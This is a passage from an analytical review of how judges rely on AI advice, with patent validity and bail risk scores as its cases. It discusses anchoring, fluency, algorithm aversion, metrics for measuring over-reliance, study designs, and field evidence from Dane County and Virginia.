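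These experiments apply most directly to patent damages. If an AI system suggested a royalty of $4 per lamp when 40 cents was reasonable, a judge who thought $4 absurd might still settle on 80 cents. Obviousness is different because the answer is yes or no. Whether anchoring affects that answer in the same way depends on what causes anchoring. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) discusses three possible explanations.

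One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. A judge who starts from a recommendation of "obvious" might look for reasons to change that answer and give up early. Another explanation is that considering an anchor brings to mind examples consistent with it. A judge considering whether the combination was obvious may think of stairway lights and other devices with a built-in delay, and then find the patent owner's expert less convincing. Both explanations could apply to a yes-or-no question.

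The remaining explanation is that a first number changes how people use a scale without changing their sense of what they are measuring. Frederick and Mochon found that people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight in pounds gave lower estimates for a giraffe's. But thinking about the raccoon did not change people's estimates of how many grand pianos would balance the giraffe. If this explains the damages experiments, an AI royalty figure would distort a damages award, but an AI's answer that an invention is obvious would not affect the judge in the same way.

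There is some evidence that judges have difficulty disregarding information even when their decision doesn't involve choosing a number. Guthrie describes an experiment in which judges had to decide whether a film studio had promised a consultant a producer credit. Some of them listened to a recording in which the consultant told his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Of these 36 judges, 24 ruled that the conversation was privileged, so they should have ignored it. Of those 24, 29.2 percent decided for the consultant, compared with 55.6 percent of judges who had not heard about the recording. A judge who decides to disregard an AI answer may have the same difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because the recording contained a true and highly relevant fact, while the AI answer in the lamp case contains a false claim.

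Judges in patent cases are also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, 24 percent of participants who assessed a flood risk in advance thought it justified a precaution. Among participants who learned that a flood had occurred, 57 percent thought it had been so likely that failing to take the precaution was negligent. In the lamp case, the patent itself shows the judge that a bicycle lamp with a light sensor works, which would incline the judge to think the step was obvious. The judge would therefore be more likely to accept a wrong AI answer of "obvious" than a wrong answer of "not obvious".

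Experience reduces anchoring but does not eliminate it, according to studies that Rachlinski and colleagues cite. A first answer should therefore influence a judge who knows little about lamps more than it would influence an electrical engineer. Nobody appears to have tested this with judges in patent cases.

### The persuasive effect of fluent reasons

An LLM usually gives reasons for its conclusion, and well-written reasons can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. In the lamp case, the explanation is easy to follow and uses the technical terms correctly. A judge who checks whether the reasons support the conclusion will find that they do, because the combination probably was obvious if the garden-lamp patent describes a delay. Legal training prepares judges well to test this kind of argument, but the error is in the premise that the patent describes a delay, and the judge can find it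 only by reading the patent.

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, thinks that polished AI answers are more dangerous than the invented citations that get most of the attention. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), she describes a ruling as the result of many small decisions, such as how to frame an issue or which facts matter. An AI system can make all of them in seconds and present only the finished analysis. For the lamp, one such decision would be to treat the headlights as a problem that a delay solves. If the system started instead from why designers kept sensors off vehicles, it could reach the opposite conclusion, but the judge would not see that it had made a choice. She offers this as an opinion from her own work, not as a research finding.

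Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that LLMs put fluent language ahead of factual accuracy and that their human-like output encourages lawyers and judges to over-rely on it. Her article does not test this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency a plausible concern but reports no direct test of it in the clinical studies it reviewed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians using an LLM for diagnostic reasoning showed automation bias, even when its advice was wrong. Fluency could explain this, but the physicians may also have been saving effort or crediting the system with expertise. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give one group wrong advice in polished prose and another group the same advice in clumsy prose.

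The AI's reasons can also help a judge find a mistake. If the AI answers only "obvious", the judge has nothing specific to check, but a judge can check a claim about a delay in a four-page patent in a few minutes. Technical difficulty probably makes fluent reasons more persuasive on balance, because a generalist judge can tell whether an explanation reads well but not whether a circuit would fail. An explanation too technical for the judge to follow might be less persuasive. Neither suggestion has been tested.

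### Distrust and prior beliefs

Algorithm aversion makes judges less willing to accept AI advice. A judge with a strong aversion would reject the wrong answer about the lamp simply because it came from a machine, and would reject a correct answer for the same reason. Aversion therefore protects against commission errors, but it also leads judges to reject good advice.

Scepticism can be more useful than that. A week before the main task, Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants about their attitudes to AI and automation, and these attitudes predicted performance better than anything else. Sceptical participants found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting whatever the AI suggested. (The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may also have been more careful people.)

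Publicity about AI mistakes may have made judges more sceptical of AI, but perhaps not of its technical explanations. A judge who has heard about rulings that cited nonexistent cases might look up every citation in an AI answer and still accept its description of a lamp's circuit without checking it.

Technical difficulty might increase judges' aversion to AI advice, since some will refuse to rely on an answer they cannot evaluate, but others may feel they cannot manage without the advice. Obviousness also depends on what an ordinary human designer would have thought, and a judge may doubt that AI can determine this. The net effect on judges' reliance is unknown.

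Judges may also trust AI advice only when it fits their prior beliefs, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public administration, call selective adherence. A judge who thinks that patent offices grant too many weak patents might immediately accept an answer that the lamp was obvious, but ask a clerk to check an answer that it was not. Over many cases, this judge would accept some recommendations and reject others, which could look like independent judgment even if the AI system had never changed the judge's mind.

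Selective adherence should be weaker on narrow technical questions, because a generalist judge is unlikely to have firm beliefs about light sensors. But the judge may have firm views about patents, or about large companies that copy small ones, and those views could have more influence when the judge cannot assess the technology. These points are also inferences.

### Opposing argument and written reasons

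Experiments usually leave out features of litigation that could correct a wrong answer. The judges in the damages studies read a short description alone, without lawyers arguing about the right amount. In a real case, the patent owner has a strong reason to find the mistake about the delay and can tell the judge that the passage does not exist. The judge can then easily check that specific claim in a short document. This works only if the patent owner knows what the AI system told the judge.

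Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, counts adversarial proceedings and the duty to give reasons among the elements of a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, and argues that using AI can strain both. She describes laboratory studies by Thibaut and Walker in which people, whatever the outcome, considered adversarial procedures fairer than inquisitorial ones, where the judge leads the inquiry. The main reason was that the parties had more control over presenting evidence and arguments. The studies measured perceptions of fairness, not how often opposing argument corrects a judge's mistake.

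When opposing experts disagree on a technical question and the judge cannot tell who is right, the judge may have more reason to rely on AI. If two engineers disagree about the headlights, for example, an AI system may look like a neutral third expert. Peluso Lopes criticises the broader contrast between biased human judges and supposedly objective machines. In the lamp case, the system would have no financial interest in the result, but its statement about the delay could still be false. No study appears to have tested whether disagreement between experts makes judges more likely to follow AI.

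Having to write reasons could also help because a judge who has to explain why the skilled person would have combined the two documents may look in the garden-lamp patent for the sentence about the delay and discover that it is missing. Rachlinski and colleagues say that making people explain their choices generally reduces anchoring. But they also cite their own 2009 study, in which asking judges to explain their decisions did not reduce the effect of an irrelevant anchor on damages, perhaps because a judge can give sensible reasons for either a large award or a small one. Requiring reasons is more promising for obviousness, where the reasons have to refer to particular documents.

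*Check the box!* reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations. Judges sign their decisions and can expect an appeal, so they may also be more careful. This responsibility may have a stronger effect than the bonus that did not help Beck and colleagues' participants.

An LLM can weaken this safeguard by writing the reasons for the judge. The judge could then issue a full explanation of why the lamp was obvious without having worked through the headlight problem. Judges are more tempted to let an LLM write the reasons in technically difficult cases, where the reasons are harder both to write and to check.

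Adding more judges may not solve the problem. *Check the box!* describes another flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The same could happen on a panel of three legally trained judges who all read the same AI answer. A colleague who understood the circuit, however, might ask to see the page that describes the delay.

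## Measuring whether a judge defers too much

If a court's judges gave the same answer as an AI system on 88 of 100 questions, their agreement rate is 88 percent. A rate this high could mean that the judges deferred heavily, or that they and the system were both usually right. Two good engineers working independently would agree on most questions about a lamp's circuit. To tell whether the judges deferred too much, a researcher needs to know what they would have decided without the advice and whether the advice was correct.

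*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice when they should. Eight reported the agreement rate, which Raees and Papangelis say cannot show this. They say the same of trust questionnaires, since people can express great trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Twenty of the experiments used lay participants, so these measures have had little testing on professionals.

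### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Judges answer a hundred claim construction questions. Each has two possible answers, such as a broad or a narrow reading of "sensor", and only one is right. The table shows how many they get right with and without advice from an AI system that is right on 80 of the questions.

| | AI right (80 questions) | AI wrong (20 questions) | All 100 |
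|---|---|---|---|
| Judges right without advice | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| Judges right with advice | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Judges agree with AI, without advice | 57 | 7 | 64 |
| Judges agree with AI, with advice | 76 | 12 | 88 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so when the AI is wrong, a judge who is also wrong has given the same answer. With advice, the judges agree with the AI on 76 questions where it is right and 12 where it is wrong, an agreement rate of 88 percent. But judges who never saw the advice would have given the same answer as the AI on 64 questions.

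*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the over-reliance rate as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person also gives. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The under-reliance rate is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person rejects, which is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent.

An over-reliance rate of 60 percent overstates the harm from wrong advice, because unaided judges make the same mistake on 7 of the 20 questions, or 35 percent. Judges who receive the wrong advice make 12 errors on those questions, 5 more than they would without it. The correct advice prevents 19 errors on the other 80 questions, so overall accuracy rises by 14 points.

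If the judges had followed the AI every time, they would have been right on 80 questions. They do better because they override it 12 times and are right 8 of those times. It would be a mistake for them either to defer completely or to ignore the AI. They could still improve by catching more of its errors, and the 5 additional errors matter to the parties who lose because of them. If a harmful change did more than 3.8 times as much damage as a helpful one did good, the advice would do more harm than good even though it raised accuracy.

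The result also depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose the judges still accepted 95 percent of its correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, but the AI was right on only half the questions. The judges would then be right on 67.5 percent of questions with advice and about 68 percent without it. A court therefore cannot apply a result to another AI system or another kind of question without knowing how often the AI is right in that setting.

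When a losing party shows that a judge adopted a wrong AI answer, the same figures can be used to estimate the chance that the advice changed the outcome. In the example, the judge adopts a wrong answer 12 times but would have made 7 of those mistakes without the AI, so the chance for any one of the 12 cases is about 42 percent.

### What a first answer adds

Comparing judges with and without advice shows only the net change in their answers. To see who changed their minds, a researcher can ask each judge to answer, then show the advice and ask for a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this at least once. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions a person switches to agree with the system, divided by the number on which they initially disagreed with it.

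Suppose the judges' first answers match the unaided results in the table, and no judge changes an answer that matches the AI's. The judges initially disagree with the AI on 36 questions. The AI is right on 23 of these and wrong on 13. The judges switch on 19 of the 23 and 5 of the 13, so the switch fraction is 24 out of 36, or 67 percent.

That number does not show whether they switched on the right questions. Other judges could start with the same answers and also switch 24 times, but on 11 of the 23 questions where the AI is right and all 13 where it is wrong. Their switch fraction would still be 67 percent and their agreement rate 88 percent, but they would be right on only 68 questions, two fewer than without advice.

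*Knowing About Knowing* gives two formulas that separate these groups. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who starts out right keeps that answer despite wrong advice. The first group of judges scores 83 percent (19 of 23) on the first measure and 62 percent (8 of 13) on the second, while the other group scores 48 percent and zero.

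Published over-reliance rates are not always comparable because studies define over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when someone starts with the right answer and changes it to match wrong advice. The first group of judges did this 5 times in 13, or 38 percent. Their rate is 60 percent under Li and colleagues' definition, which also counts mistakes they would have made anyway.

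A first answer is also less informative if the judge had no real opinion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction about each case before they use the AI's. But a generalist judge asked whether a circuit contains a delay may only be guessing, and it is sensible to drop a guess when better information arrives. Researchers could separate guesses from considered opinions by asking judges how confident they are in their first answers.

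A switch fraction also does not measure any effect of advice that confirms the judge's first answer. In the example, the judges and the AI start with the same wrong answer on 7 questions. A judge might have reread the patent and found the mistake if the AI had not agreed.

### Numerical answers and drafts

When the answer is a number, such as a royalty, researchers can measure how far a judge moves towards the advice:

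> weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is 0 if a judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. Suppose a judge first estimates a royalty of 40 cents per lamp, sees an AI suggestion of $4 and settles on 80 cents. The judge moved 40 cents towards a suggestion that was $3.60 away, so the weight of advice is 0.40 divided by 3.60, or about 0.11, which is low even though the royalty doubled.

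The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was good, so a researcher still needs some idea of a reasonable royalty. For a question with two answers, the weight is 1 if the judge switches and 0 if not, so the average weight is the switch fraction.

These measures are harder to apply to an LLM. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that its output may be partly right, and a user may accept one part and reject another. The user may also ask several follow-up questions, so the advice doesn't arrive all at once. They suggest measuring how much text a user changes, how closely the edited text keeps the original meaning, and whether the user opens the sources.

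Counting the false factual statements in an AI draft that remain in the judgment would be a more useful measure of deference than counting the judge's changes. The number of changes could mislead because a judge who checks every sentence of an accurate draft may change nothing, while another may rewrite the whole draft and keep the false statement that the garden-lamp patent describes a delay.

### Finding the right answer in a patent case

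In the worked example, someone knew which answers were right. The parties in a real patent case are usually in court because they disagree about the answer, so a researcher needs some other benchmark.

*Practice Makes Perfect?*, a study of claim construction, used reversal rates to test whether trial judges improve with experience. But reversal rates can also change because the appeal court changes its approach. In *Informal Deference*, Anderson and Menell (2013) found that the Federal Circuit's reversal rate for claim construction fell from 44 percent in 2004 to 16.5 percent in 2009. The rate fell for every judge on the court and in nearly every area of technology. They concluded that the court had begun to defer informally to trial judges after its 2005 decision in *Phillips*.

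Trial judges may have improved too, but probably not enough to cut their mistakes by more than 60 percent in five years. If they had all started using an AI system in 2005, the reversal rate would have made it look like a great success. The legal standard also changed in January 2015, when the Supreme Court partly ended the Federal Circuit's practice of reviewing claim construction without deference to the trial judge, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Teva Decision Will Be Felt in Future Patent Claim Construction Hearings*.

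Recent appeal figures are too broad to give an error rate for claim construction. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the Federal Circuit affirmed 70 percent of IP appeals from the patent office, the district courts and the International Trade Commission in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of issue. Perkins Coie's *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2025* attributes a fall in the affirmance rate that year mainly to more mixed decisions, and a researcher would have to decide whether to count each of those as an error. The figures also exclude cases that settle or that nobody appeals.

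Reversals are most useful when the appeal court identifies a factual mistake that anyone can check, such as a reference to a passage that is not in the patent.

A foreign court's ruling on the same invention is an unreliable benchmark for a judge's decision. *Patent litigation in Europe* reports that most patents litigated in more than one of the European countries it examined had different outcomes in different countries. A researcher who treated the foreign ruling as correct would find many "errors" even where no AI was involved. Some of the differences may come from different evidence or arguments.

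The law may also differ between countries. Data in *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder* (2019) show that, in a group of American patents whose owners also applied to four other patent offices, 25 percent were refused by at least one of them. This is not the rate of weak American patents, because the offices judge obviousness differently. A later paper with the same title separates lenient standards from failures to apply an office's own standard, and estimates that fewer than 10 percent of granted patents fall below the standard of the office that granted them. A foreign decision is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge's answer is correct, though it could help a researcher find questions on which competent people disagree.

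A researcher could ask a panel of experienced patent judges to answer each question independently, without AI, and treat the majority answer as correct. The judges would all need to apply the same country's law to the same documents. Engineers could answer a narrower question, such as whether a circuit contains a delay, but would need legal instructions to decide whether an invention was obvious.

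Even occasional mistakes by the panel distort the results. Suppose the panel in the worked example gives the wrong answer to a random tenth of the questions. It wrongly marks 8 of the AI's 80 correct answers as errors and misses 2 of its 20 real errors. The AI now appears wrong on 26 questions, and the judges' measured over-reliance rate rises from 60 to about 71 percent, because it includes cases where judges rightly followed a correct answer that the panel had marked as an error.

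The rate for unaided judges also rises, from 35 to 46 percent, so the difference between the groups remains about 25 points. The difference is stable here because advice raises agreement by similar amounts whether the AI is right or wrong, which may not be true of real judges. Still, the comparison with unaided judges is probably more reliable than the over-reliance rate alone.

Questions that split the panel are often the ones that reach a court, so it would be better for the researcher to report their results separately than to remove them.

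**Planted errors.** A researcher can also deliberately put a mistake into the advice. If the garden-lamp patent contains no delay and the advice says it does, everyone can agree the advice is wrong. This is the most reliable of the four benchmarks for factual questions. It is less useful for deciding whether a claim was obvious. If the AI's original recommendation of "not obvious" was doubtful, changing it to "obvious" does not make it wrong.

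Planting errors also provides enough wrong answers to study. The worked example has only 20. If just one judge in each group responded to each of them, a difference as large as that between 35 and 60 percent could arise by chance about one time in ten. A study could show the same planted errors to many judges, but it would then measure how they respond to those errors rather than to the ones AI systems usually make, which might be harder to notice than a missing passage in a four-page document. Researchers should plant errors only in closed or simulated cases.

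### Designs that isolate the effect of advice

In the most direct design, a random half of the judges receive AI advice and the rest receive none. Random assignment matters because judges who choose to use AI may, for example, be busier or less familiar with the technology than those who do not, and either could affect their accuracy. If all the judges decide the same cases, differences between cases cannot explain the result either.

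Researchers have to randomise whatever they want to measure the effect of. Li and colleagues asked 284 people to predict a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. All of them saw an AI prediction, and some also saw explanations that an LLM had written in support of it. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. Because everyone saw the prediction, the experiment could not show how many people would have made the same mistakes without it.

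For disputed questions, a researcher can randomise the content of the advice. Half the judges might see a recommendation to read "sensor" broadly, and the other half a recommendation to read it narrowly, with equally good reasons for each. If 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second chose the broad reading, the advice would have made a difference of 30 percentage points. This design needs no answer key because it measures how strongly advice influences judges, not whether they were right to follow it.

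Either design can include planted errors. The researcher can give some judges correct advice, some judges advice with a specific mistake, and others no advice. The group with no advice shows how many judges would have made the mistake anyway, which corresponds to the 35 percent in the worked example.

Recording judges' answers before they see the AI's advice shows which judges change their minds, but it may also change how they behave. It makes them work through the patent first, which a judge in chambers could skip by asking the AI immediately. That work may leave them better prepared to spot a mistake in the advice, or they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Judges might also correct themselves on a second reading without any advice.

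Researchers can measure these effects by randomly assigning judges to four groups. One group answers without advice, another sees the advice immediately, and a third answers both before and after seeing it. The fourth answers twice without advice, which shows how often judges change their minds on their own. If the judges who saw the advice immediately made more of the AI's mistakes than those who answered first, a study that used only the two-step method would have underestimated the problem.

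### How a trial can change the judges it studies

Judges may respond differently to AI advice if they receive it in only some cases rather than in all of them. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, criticise trials that randomise by case, so that the same judge sees advice in some cases and not in others. A judge who wants to treat cases consistently might mostly ignore advice that is available in only half of them. If the court later supplied it in every case, the same judge might start to rely on it.

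Raji and Liu define a judge's responsiveness as the probability of following a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view. In one version of their model, responsiveness rises with the share of cases in which the judge has seen advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that responsiveness is 50 percent when judges receive advice in half their cases and 80 percent when they receive it in all of them, and that judges who followed every recommendation would make 20 more narrow readings per 100 cases than they would on their own. In a trial that gave advice in a random half of cases, judges would make 10 more narrow readings per 100 cases with advice than per 100 without it. If they received advice in every case, they would make 16 more per 100 than they would on their own.

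The trial could also overestimate the effect of adopting the system fully. In another version of the model, judges can act on only so many warnings and respond less as warnings accumulate. A judge who sees a few recommendations to revoke a patent might investigate each one, but stop responding once every case comes with one.

Responsiveness may also fall when judges see the system make mistakes. This is a particular problem in studies with planted errors, because judges who notice several may become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually right. Researchers can reduce the risk by planting few errors and not telling participants which answers were wrong until the end. The effect may be small, though, since early errors made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

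Raji and Liu drew their conclusions from mathematical models and simulations, not from observing judges in different kinds of trial. The simulations used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. They show how far the results could change if judges behaved as the models assume, but whether judges do so is still unknown.

Raji and Liu suggest randomising by judge as well as by case, so that some judges receive advice in every case and others never do. This is closer to how a court would use the system, but it requires many judges. With only ten judges in each group, one or two who were unusually sympathetic to patent owners could noticeably affect the result. Another option is to give each judge one period with advice in every case and another without it, in random order. This would require fewer judges, but habits from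 the first period might carry over into the second.

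## What judges do with risk scores in criminal courts

The best field evidence on how judges use algorithmic advice comes from studies of bail and sentencing. Some American judges see a risk score, a statistical estimate of a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court, before they decide. None of these studies involved a patent, and the tools were much simpler than an LLM.

### Why researchers study bail

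Bail decisions are useful to researchers because later events can show whether a prediction was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores, that whether a defendant misses court or commits a new offence is a fairly clear benchmark, while the legal correctness of an opinion is very hard to measure.

Criminal courts also make enough similar decisions to analyse. Dane County, Wisconsin, had 1,891 in a year, whereas a court that ruled on 30 patents a year would need more than 60 years to make as many. A risk tool can produce a recommendation for every case, even when the judge never sees it, so researchers can measure how often judges would have agreed with the tool anyway.

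Most of the tools are simple statistical formulas that are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly, if one defendant later missed court and another did not, the tool would give the first a higher risk score 64 to 73 percent of the time. Judges have good reason to override such a tool often, and they might treat a system that was right nine times in ten quite differently.

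### One judge in Dane County

Soon after an arrest, a judge in Dane County must choose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, each on a six-point scale, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A further formula combines these ratings with local considerations and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

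*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of this tool that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the information behind them for the even-numbered cases. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and ties to the area. The published analyses cover the first year and count only each person's first case.

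Only one judge took part in the trial. Raji and Liu state this directly, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write that "the same human judge" decided the cases with and without the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi refer to "judges", which makes the trial sound broader than it was. The 1,891 cases give a fairly detailed picture of one person's decisions, but they cannot show how much judges differ.

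The percentages below come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Score not shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash when the tool recommended cash | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| Judge required cash when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
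| Judge required cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation, so most of the agreement was not due to deference. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70 percent as the agreement rate when the judge saw the score.) Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is unlikely to be chance. If seeing the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, it changed the judge's decision in about 19 percent of the cases in which the two would otherwise have disagreed.

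Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. With the score, the judge required cash more often when the tool recommended it and less often when the tool did not, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Either change alone could be partly due to chance, but together they account for the rise in agreement between the judge and the tool.

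### Whether the judge made fewer mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake at a bail hearing. One is to release someone on a signature bond who then misses court or reoffends, and the other is to require cash from someone who would have done neither. Court records show the first kind but usually not the second, because nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Because assignment was random, about the same share of people in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people received signature bonds in one group, the judge must have required cash from more of them. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the groups in the number of needless cash demands, but not the number in either group.

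Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either kind of mistake. In Imai and colleagues' published data, 211 of the 705 people released on a signature without the score committed a new offence, compared with 202 of the 705 released with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but by the usual formula, a simple comparison of two groups of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the total rate of mistakes about new offences. Statistical adjustment can narrow that margin, but the trial could still have missed a change of a few points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also present their results as an illustration of their method on interim data, not as the trial's final findings.

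The tool alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 percent, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every recommendation would have led to needless cash bail more often. Llama 3, an open LLM, was also harsher than the judge when they gave it the same information about each person. The judge was therefore right not to defer completely, but the individual overrides were not necessarily good. When the researchers examined them separately, they found no clear sign that the score had helped the judge choose when to depart from it.

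Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the recommendation would help. Their best rule for preventing mistakes about new offences was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag. That rule would have reduced the mistake rate by only about one percentage point.

The trial may also have understated how much scores would affect the judge's decisions if every case had one, since the judge saw scores in only half the cases. Imai and colleagues tested for a related problem, whether the share of cases with a score on one hearing date affected decisions on the next. They found no sign of this over 274 dates, but their test could reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also would not detect a judge who had decided at the outset to give the scores little weight.

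### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003. It recommends diversion, an alternative to prison, for offenders it rates as low risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied its effects using observational data and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges frequently overrode the recommendations and that the tool's influence fell over time.

The fall in reliance is evidence that judges do not inevitably become more dependent on a tool as they get used to it, but it does not show why these judges relied on it less. They may have learned where the tool went wrong, or they may have lost interest in it and so ignored good recommendations along with bad ones.

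Frequent overrides do not prove careful judgment either. Stevenson and Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read as a possible sign of racial bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature wanted the tool to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so judges may have relied on it too little to achieve that. The simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them because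 of a danger the score missed, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

### When judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) asked whether judges who override a bail algorithm do better than the algorithm. They studied 62 judges who were assigned cases at random. Each judge therefore received a broadly similar mix of defendants, which made it easier to attribute differences in results to the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

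To find out why, Angelova and colleagues collected details from the case reports that could have influenced the judges, such as aggravating circumstances, a pretrial officer's recommendation, and whether the defendant was homeless or had an address in another state. They then trained models to predict the judges' decisions. The extra details improved the predictions for the more successful judges but made them worse for the others.

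The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. Both groups used information beyond the score, but the successful judges seem to have chosen more relevant information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this explanation as suggestive because it is based on only 62 judges.

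In the lamp case, a judge might reject an AI answer of "obvious" for a good reason, such as convincing evidence from the patent owner's expert about the glare of headlights, or for a bad one, such as the patent owner being a small family company. Both would count as overrides, so a court that only counted overrides would learn little about whether its judges were using AI well.

### Earlier laboratory studies

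Laboratory studies from 2019 also found that algorithmic advice had modest effects, but their participants were not judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. This figure may understate the advice's influence, because participants who already agreed with it had no reason to change. If they had agreed in, say, 65 percent of cases, they would have changed one in five of the predictions that differed from the advice.

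In a study by Green and Chen, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, though its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. Unlike the judge in Dane County, these participants would have done better on average by deferring more to the algorithm.

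### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" on risk scores. They base this on the frequent overrides, the fall in the tool's influence in Virginia and the lack of a significant effect on mistakes in Dane County. They add that good studies have covered only a few tools, mostly in the United States, and that their own review was not systematic.

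The evidence for modest effects is not uniform. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found that risk tools reduced imprisonment and detention, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cite the meta-analysis, call this reduction small, but it would mean that a court that would otherwise have locked up 40 percent of defendants would lock up about 30 percent. A better reason to discount the result is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

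A more basic difficulty is that none of these field studies identified which recommendations were wrong and then measured how often judges followed them when they would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose again that the recommendation never pushed the Dane County judge the opposite way. The figures in the table then imply that seeing it led the judge to require cash from about 28 people who would otherwise have received a signature bond. If half of them would have caused no trouble, 14 people had to find bail money because the judge followed a wrong recommendation. The other 14 decisions would have been improvements, so the total number of mistakes would not have changed.

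The recommendation would also have led the judge to give signature bonds to about 21 people who would otherwise have had to pay. It may have corrected a first impression that was too harsh. Or the judge may have read the police officer's account less carefully because the tool had flagged no serious risk, and missed a warning in it, which would be an omission error. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

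Average effects can hide differences between groups of defendants. Imai and colleagues used their own statistical model, not the tool's ratings, to group defendants by how they would probably have behaved under different bail decisions. They found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women in every group. For new violent offences, it may have made the judge stricter towards men in the riskier groups but not towards men in the safe group. The tool may therefore have helped the judge distinguish riskier men from safer men, without doing the same for women.

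Judges who often override a risk score may still defer to other advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges said they considered many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true in some courts, judges there may override the tool because they are deferring to the prosecutor.

The field studies show that judges did not simply adopt these tools' recommendations. This is useful evidence against the strongest fears about automation bias, but much weaker evidence that judges notice when a particular recommendation is wrong.

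### From bail to patent validity

Most of the differences between bail and patent validity decisions suggest that judges would defer more to AI in patent cases, although some of the extra deference would be warranted. No study has compared the two, so these are inferences.

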